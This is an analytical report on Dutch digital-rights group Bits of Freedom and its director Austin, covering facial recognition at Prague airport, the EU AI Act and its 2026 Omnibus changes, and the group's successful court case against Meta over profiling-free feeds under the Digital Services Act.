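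Prague airport gives some idea of what police gain from facial recognition. According to Passport.news' *Prague Airport Halts Facial Recognition System* (2025), the system had identified 155 fugitives since 2019, about two a month, including people suspected of serious crimes. The number does not show how many of them officers would have caught at passport control anyway.

The same airport shows how the conditions work. Police switched the cameras off in August 2025, after years of criticism from IuRe and a finding by the Czech data protection authority that the system was illegal. Radio Prague International's *Prague Airport halts facial recognition over EU AI rules* reported that police now needed a court's approval. Czechia then passed a law and the cameras came back on, which EDRi regretted in *A push back to Czech football club‘s plan*. Expats.cz's *AI facial recognition cleared to return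 to Prague airport under strict limits* describes the High Court's permit as temporary. The permit requires the police to keep the system off the internet and have trained staff check the matches.

IuRe, writing for EDRi (2024), argued that the Act requires court approval for each person on the list, while the interior ministry wanted courts to be able to approve whole categories of people. A judge who approves a category never sees the evidence against the people in it, so approval would be a much weaker safeguard.

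### The coalition's verdict

On 3 April 2024 a broad coalition of digital-rights and social justice groups assessed the final text of the AI Act in AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). Benaissa contributed for Bits of Freedom. The ban on live identification included none of the three changes the open letter had requested in 2022.

The coalition claimed some successes. Public authorities that use high-risk AI, such as recruitment or education systems, will have to register it in an EU database. Many users of high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them, and the systems must be accessible to people with disabilities. But the coalition doubted that the assessments would prevent much harm, because organisations must list the risks but don't have to decide whether they are acceptable. Negotiators had also removed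 a duty to consult the people affected.

Most of its criticism concerned the police, border control and the security services. The police and migration authorities register their systems in a part of the database that the public cannot see. The Act bans emotion recognition in offices but allows it at borders, where people have far less power to object. The Act does not apply to systems used solely for national security, so a government could invoke national security to introduce biometric mass surveillance without any of the Act's safeguards.

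The coalition objected that companies are allowed to decide for themselves whether a system on the high-risk list is really high-risk, and blamed industry lobbying for this. European companies are also allowed to sell systems abroad that are illegal in the EU.

Some of the coalition's verdict goes too far. It warned that the rules for recorded images set a lower threshold than existing data protection law. But Article 26 of the Act leaves the EU directive on police data in force, so police must comply with both the directive and the Act. The coalition also wrote that the Act "paves the way" for legal live facial recognition for the first time in the EU. This turned out to be true in Prague, and the Act gave the Czech government a model for its law. But police there had already used the cameras for seven years without a judge's involvement, and they stopped when the Act required it. A full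 ban would have protected travellers better only if someone had enforced it.

### The law since 2025

The original bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Bits of Freedom's *Halfway through the Implementation of the AI Regulation?* (2025) welcomed them but described the practices as now prohibited "at least in principle". The group had joined EDRi in urging the Commission to keep to the timetable for the rest of the Act, and in July 2025 the Commission confirmed there would be no delay.

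Four months later the Commission proposed one, as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. Jahangir (2025) reported in *What Is Europe Trying to Achieve With Its Omnibus and Sovereignty Push?* that civil society organisations called the package the "biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". The part on AI became law as the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It explains that technical standards and national supervision were late, which made compliance harder than expected.

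The Omnibus added the bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It did not change the exceptions for live facial recognition, but it postponed most duties for high-risk systems, including the rules for police searches of recorded images, to 2 December 2027. According to the text published in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), public authorities generally have until August 2030 to comply for systems on the market before 2 December 2027, unless the design changes significantly. The safeguards that the coalition considered too weak in 2024 may therefore not apply to some police systems until August 2030, and until then protection will depend on existing data protection law.

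A less noticed change in the Omnibus could help people who suspect discrimination. Organisations that use AI may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. Without such data, it is difficult to find out whether a system treats an ethnic group unfairly. The Omnibus does not require organisations to test their systems for bias in this way.

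Two of the Dutch bodies responsible for fundamental rights under the Act are the data protection authority and the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the national human rights institute. The institute's *Overzicht van grondrechtenbescherming in de AI-verordening* (2025) is a practical guide for other supervisors. Under the Omnibus, such bodies can request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the company or agency if necessary. This gives them a way to see how a system works, which the judges in the SyRI case did not have.

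### Power, rights and existential risk

The campaign's website summarises its view of surveillance as "the powerful watch the powerless". Bits of Freedom similarly argues that biometrics, like other profiling, sorts people and shifts power from citizens to governments and technology companies. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* applies this reasoning to the whole AI industry, and adds that the public stands to lose control over its future whether or not the technology works well. Austin's CPDP biography describes Bits of Freedom's goal as a society in which people can hold power accountable. That goal fits the same view, but it isn't evidence of what Austin thinks about AI.

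In 2023 much attention went to a different concern, the existential risk that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. An open letter in March called for a pause in developing the largest systems. Two Dutch researchers, Wim Nuijten and Daniel Kapitan, supported it in Cursor's *AI has the potential to save humanity*. In May some 350 people, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, as Graphic News' *Deskundigen op het gebied van kunstmatige intelligentie waarschuwen* (2023) reported.

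No known statement by Austin or Bits of Freedom addresses existential risk or either letter. The group's 2025 article on the AI Act mentions general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT only to explain that their makers face new transparency and accountability requirements. This does not show that Austin dismisses the larger risks.

Others have argued that present harms should come first. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier quotes with approval Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who thought most signatories of the May statement believed runaway AI was some way off. If so, they wrote, more urgent risks deserve more weight, since AI is already causing harm and will undermine freedom in the hands of "power-hungry governments and unscrupulous corporations". Their premise dates from 2023, and the argument weakens as AI becomes more capable.

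The stronger accusation, that talk of extinction distracts politicians from present harms, requires evidence that politicians were distracted. The AI Act is a reasonable test, because the EU was negotiating it when both letters appeared. Police use of biometrics was still one of the largest obstacles to a deal that December, according to Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*, so the negotiators had not forgotten about surveillance. The coalition lost that argument because the negotiators were willing to let police use the technology.

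Rules on surveillance and discrimination also leave many of AI's risks uncovered. Nuijten and Kapitan supported a pause while the AI Act was unfinished and systems such as GPT-4 were developing quickly. Article 5 of the final Act does not specifically ban AI that escapes human control or helps someone build a biological weapon. Other provisions address such dangers by requiring the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The changes requested in the letter of May 2022 would not have addressed these dangers.

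The two concerns overlap in places. The coalition opposed the national security exemption because of mass surveillance, but the exemption also removes the Act's safeguards when security services use AI for more dangerous purposes. People can also hold both concerns. Schneier had signed the statement on extinction and still agreed that the urgent harms deserved more weight.

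## The Digital Services Act and the lawsuit against Meta, 2020 to 2026

The Digital Services Act, unlike the AI Act, gave people a way to refuse the feeds that Facebook and Instagram compile for them, at least on paper. Austin has spoken publicly about this law and the power of large platforms, so Austin's own views are much easier to establish here than on facial recognition.

### What Austin wanted from the law

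The European Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020. A month later, Bits of Freedom's position paper *Analyse Digital Services Act en Digital Markets Act* (2021), which lists Rejo Zenger as the contact, argued that the proposal lacked ambition and mostly wrote existing practice into law. The group welcomed the proposed requirement that platforms explain how they rank posts, but thought such explanations fairly worthless to users who had no comparable site to move to.

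Bits of Freedom therefore asked for interoperability, which would, for example, let WhatsApp users exchange messages with people on other apps. It also wanted limits on the use of personal data for advertising and ranking. It did not ask platforms to remove more posts, and it supported their conditional exemption from liability for what users publish, because platforms that fear liability restrict more speech.

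Austin spoke to members of the Dutch House of Representatives on 10 February 2022, while the EU was still negotiating the Digital Services Act. According to the Tweede Kamer's verbatim record, *Verslag van een rondetafelgesprek* (2022), Austin said two things were new about online communication: a few very large companies dominated the market, and they made their money by tracking and profiling people and letting others pay to influence them. Platforms therefore tried to maximise the time users spent on them and the data users produced. In Austin's view, this favoured extreme posts and pushed aside material that made advertisers nervous.

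Austin told the MPs that the platforms' interests matched those of an open and free society only by coincidence, and that the companies would never adopt measures against their commercial interests. The second claim was a little too strong, because a month after the hearing Meta added a chronological feed to Facebook and Instagram before any law required one, although the DSA was close to agreement by then.

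Austin described a more radical remedy than anything in the 2018 article on YouTube. Facebook stores the accounts and posts and decides which software ranks them. Austin suggested separating these two layers so that outsiders could supply the ranking. For instance, the House of Representatives could make its own recommender system for YouTube that people could subscribe to. Austin also proposed smaller experiments, such as changing the one-click reactions or placing the comments above the recommended videos. Austin said nobody knew whether this would improve the debate, because only YouTube could try it.

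Van Huijstee of the Rathenau Institute, which studies the effects of technology on society, also spoke that afternoon. She cautioned that a causal link between social media and polarisation was difficult to demonstrate, partly because platforms withheld the necessary data. She also pointed to Telegram, which hosted arms dealing and nude images even though it did not rely on recommendation algorithms or advertising. Some of the harm on social media would therefore remain even if profiling disappeared.

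The negotiators reached a deal in April 2022. PONT Data&Privacy (2022) reported that Bits of Freedom considered it a success with a few snags, and quoted Austin's colleague Lotje Beek. Austin was "thrilled" by the DSA, according to *Bits of Freedom*, an account published by Civitates, a philanthropic fund for civil society, though the group had wanted more from the law. The DSA did not separate ranking from hosting, but it gave users a more limited right to a feed without profiling.

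Austin told Civitates that experience with the GDPR had taught Bits of Freedom not to expect companies to interpret the new law as it did. The group was already considering litigation. For its report *The Public Interest vs. Big Tech* (2023), the group and PILP, a Dutch public-interest litigation project, brought together more than twenty organisations to discuss how large platforms affected their work. PILP wrote a companion report on possible grounds for a lawsuit.

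### The three articles

Bits of Freedom's *Digital Services Act* (2024) explains that the DSA took full effect on 17 February 2024 and that its strictest rules apply to about twenty very large platforms and search engines. These include Facebook and Instagram, which had to follow those rules from 2023. The European Commission and the Irish regulator supervise both platforms, since Meta runs its European services from Dublin.

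The lawsuit concerned Meta's recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders the posts a user sees. These systems use people's clicks, searches, comments and likes, and the videos they watch or forward.

| Article | Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | All online platforms covered by these rules | No interface that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise seriously impairs free and informed decisions |
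| 27 | The same | Explain the main ranking criteria, and let users choose and change their preferred option directly and easily where the posts appear |
| 38 | Very large platforms | Offer at least one option without profiling for each recommender system |

Article 25 bans interfaces that designers call dark patterns, a term that appears only in the law's introductory recitals. According to *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, recital 67 includes designs that distort people's choices "either on purpose or in effect". Bits of Freedom therefore did not have to prove what Meta intended.

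Article 38 does not require platforms to make the non-profiling option the default, so a company can comply while starting every new user in the profiled feed.

### How the apps brought users back

In the summer of 2025, an Android user who wanted to see only friends' posts on Instagram, newest first, had to open a menu behind the Instagram logo on the home screen. Nothing on the screen showed that other feeds existed. The chronological feed lacked some functions, so the user had to return to the profiled feed to read a direct message. Instagram also went back to the profiled feed after the user closed and reopened the app.

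Facebook put its chronological feed in a separate menu. On both platforms, the comments under a post opened in an order based on profiling, and a user who switched to chronological order had to switch again under the next post. Bits of Freedom's *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), an official extract from the summons, describes these features. It is the claimant's document, but the court later confirmed the main points about access and resetting.

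Before suing Meta, Bits of Freedom joined other European groups in complaining to Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, in April 2025 (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). The regulator forwarded part of the complaint to the Commission. The Dutch government fell in June, and elections followed on 29 October. Austin told Civitates that control over one's "information diet" mattered as much at election time as at any other, "so we decided to go to court".

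In *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement*, Zenger explained to Jahangir (2025) why the group chose a Dutch court over the Commission. The court could rule within weeks, though only for the Netherlands, while a Commission decision would apply across Europe but could take many months. The group sent Meta formal demands on 1 August, the lawyers met on 20 August without result, and the summons followed on 8 September.

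In Bits of Freedom's announcement of the case, Austin called it "ridiculous" for a handful of US tech billionaires to determine how people in the Netherlands viewed the world, and said the surveillance and manipulation involved endangered democracy. The press quoted Maartje Knaap, the group's spokesperson, using almost the same line after the ruling. Zenger was milder, telling Jahangir that the group did not consider the profiled feed inherently bad but wanted people to have a choice.

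The summons put Facebook's Dutch users at about 9.9 million and Instagram's at 8.2 million. It also claimed that Meta's conduct directly caused harms such as polarisation, which is more than the evidence supported if Van Huijstee was right about the missing data. The case did not depend on that claim, because the judge only had to decide whether users could find the other feed and keep it.

### The ruling of 2 October 2025

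The Amsterdam District Court heard the case on 22 September and ruled ten days later, assessing each screen separately. The results below come from *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*, a summary by CADE, a project that supports civil society in digital policy.

| Screen | Instagram | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Easy enough to switch on iPhones and the website, but not on Android | Too hard, because the choice was in a menu elsewhere |
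| Comments | Easy enough | Easy enough |
| Reels (short videos) | Too hard | No feed without profiling |

Resetting the feed was also a violation. The judge reasoned that people who switch to the chronological feed have generally thought about it, and that they are not deciding to switch back when they move to another part of the app. Having to repeat the choice causes "choice fatigue", which made the reset a dark pattern under Article 25.

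The court gave Meta's Irish company two weeks to start remembering each user's choice, even after the app closes, and to make the alternative easy to reach on the screens where it had not been. For each day it failed to comply, the company would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000, up to a total of €5 million.

Bits of Freedom won only some of what it asked for. The judge refused to make Meta label screens with a term such as "Profiled", show pop-ups or disclose more about its ranking criteria. The claims against Meta's American parent and its Dutch sales company failed. The court also did not decide whether the stripped-down chronological feed was a dark pattern, because the group had complained about the missing functions without attaching a specific claim to them. This omission mattered because someone who has to leave the chronological feed to read messages has a good reason not to choose it.

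### Meta's defence

Meta said it would appeal and argued that the Commission and other EU regulators, not national courts, should deal with such questions. "Proceedings like this threaten the digital single market", a spokesperson said, according to Engadget's *Dutch court orders Meta to change its Facebook and Instagram timelines*.

This worry has some merit. Courts in 27 countries could require 27 different menus, and a judge in a fast-track case has less time and technical help than the Commission. But the DSA still allows cases in the civil courts. The Dutch government explained in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Kathmann* (2025), its reply to an MP's questions about the ruling, that Article 90 makes collective actions possible and that it considered both public supervision and private lawsuits necessary for the law to work. If national courts disagree, the EU's Court of Justice makes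 the final ruling. In the meantime, Meta could remove the difference between countries by offering the Dutch version everywhere.

Meta also pointed to its measures against election risks, but the court held that these did not replace its duties to users. Meta then argued that any order should lapse after the election and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri, in *Ineffective by design*, a July 2026 analysis for the DSA Observatory, reads the two arguments together as a sign that Meta did not intend to comply at all. This is weak evidence of intent, because lawyers often plead incompatible alternatives. Still, if the court had accepted both arguments, the order would have expired before Meta had carried it out. The judge refused to limit the order to the election period.

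Meta asked the appeal court to suspend enforcement until 31 January 2026, saying that the changes affected the core of its systems and needed privacy and security checks, testing, and approval from Apple and Google. Bits of Freedom thought a temporary solution would be quicker. On 28 October, the day before the election, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) gave Meta until 31 December to comply. The court wanted a lasting change and thought a temporary fix would save little time and carry much greater risks.

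The group had gone to court because of the election, but the Netherlands voted without the changes in place. According to Bits of Freedom (2025), Knaap called it unfortunate that Meta was no longer under pressure to act immediately.

Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. It had told the judge it needed at least twice that long, while Bits of Freedom had called two weeks practical, so both sides had misjudged or misstated the time required.

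### The appeal of 2026

Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had violated the DSA one working day before the appeal hearing, which took place on 26 January. Bits of Freedom (2026) complained that the judges and its own lawyers had prepared for nothing. According to the judgment of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026), Meta still disagreed with the finding and planned to contest it in main proceedings, where a court can examine the matter more fully than in a fast-track case. Bits of Freedom was therefore too optimistic in concluding that the changes could now be assumed to be permanent.

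Meta contested the violation on appeal until it withdrew those grounds, so Fabbri also goes too far in writing that Meta contested only procedural aspects and never engaged with whether its controls worked. That description does fit what was left for the judges to decide on 10 March.

Meta argued that the case was no longer urgent because the election was over. The court disagreed, finding the claims urgent by nature because they aimed to stop a continuing violation and to protect people's freedom to gather information, which is part of freedom of expression. About 4 per cent of users would also not see the changes until mid-March because Meta was still fixing technical problems. If the share was the same on both platforms, this meant roughly 400,000 people on Facebook alone.

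The court raised the maximum penalty to €10 million because the old limit of €5 million gave Meta too little incentive to comply. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old limit in fifty days and faced no further penalty for delay. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million. The court did not say whether Meta owed anything for the first days of January or for the users still waiting, and no payment is known.

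The rest of the group's cross-appeal failed. Bits of Freedom had argued that a small "v" beside "For You" in the iPhone app did not tell users that another feed existed, but the judges thought most people would recognise a drop-down menu. They also declined to consider the missing functions because the group had still not attached a claim to them.

In a statement published by Bits of Freedom (2026), Austin said the judgment showed once again that "Meta is not above the law". Austin said that Meta "to a degree" seemed to comply in the Netherlands on this point, but called it unacceptable that Meta continued to violate the law in other European countries. That claim is reasonable, because the DSA is the same throughout the EU and Meta had changed its apps only for Dutch users. But no court or regulator outside the Netherlands is known to have made that finding.

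Meta then took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, as Bits of Freedom announced on 21 May. The Supreme Court checks whether lower courts applied the law correctly and does not reassess the facts. According to Fabbri, a judgment for Bits of Freedom could set an important precedent for Articles 27 and 38, while one for Meta could bring back the old feeds. The precedent is less certain, because Meta had dropped its objections on those articles before the appeal court ruled. No Supreme Court judgment is known, nor any sign that Meta has started the main proceedings it announced.

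### Lawsuits by private groups

Civil society groups could bring the same arguments before courts in other member states, and Zenger told Jahangir that this would not be surprising. The main obstacle is money. Bits of Freedom had to find a substantial sum quickly, and a losing claimant may also have to pay the platform's lawyers. Although Bits of Freedom won, the district court awarded it only €2,143 in costs and the appeal court €4,697. The group had asked Meta to pay its full legal costs on appeal. The Dutch government told parliament that helping to fund civil lawsuits was not its task.

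Bits of Freedom has more recently come under political pressure. In September 2025, the Dutch regulator for digital services invited technology companies and civil society groups, including Bits of Freedom, to discuss election risks. According to Bits of Freedom, the US House Judiciary Committee called it one of several "censorous" NGOs in a February 2026 report. Austin told Civitates that the committee had presented the meeting as an attempt to interfere with free speech and elections, and called this "kind of a wake-up call" for an organisation with little experience of hostile politics. The charge of censorship does not fit the lawsuit, in which the court did not order Meta to remove or demote any posts.

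By July 2026, Fabbri notes, the Commission had still not published an official interpretation of Article 27(3), the rule on choosing a recommender system. But that month it issued preliminary findings that Meta had not properly assessed the risks of addictive design, including highly personalised recommendations. These findings may eventually lead to larger changes than the Dutch case, because they concern the profiled feed itself and a final decision would apply across the EU.

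### What users gained

Dutch users can now leave the profiled feed and stay out of it, but it remains the default. The order covers only the ranking of posts, so Meta may still collect data on people who switch, and use it for advertising as far as other laws allow.

No figures are available on how many Dutch users have switched. In August 2025, the Commission invited bids for research on topics including how often people choose a recommender system without profiling, so it evidently lacked good figures too. Fabbri ends by asking whether people will use the control they have gained.

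The answer matters more for Austin's argument than for the legal one. A right to choose is worth having even if few people use it, like the right to see one's police file. But Austin's complaint was that a handful of billionaires determine how the Dutch see the world. If nearly everyone stays in the default feed, Meta will have almost as much influence over public debate as before. The outside recommender systems that Austin described to parliament in 2022 might attract more people than a plain list of recent posts, but neither the DSA nor the ruling requires Meta to allow them.
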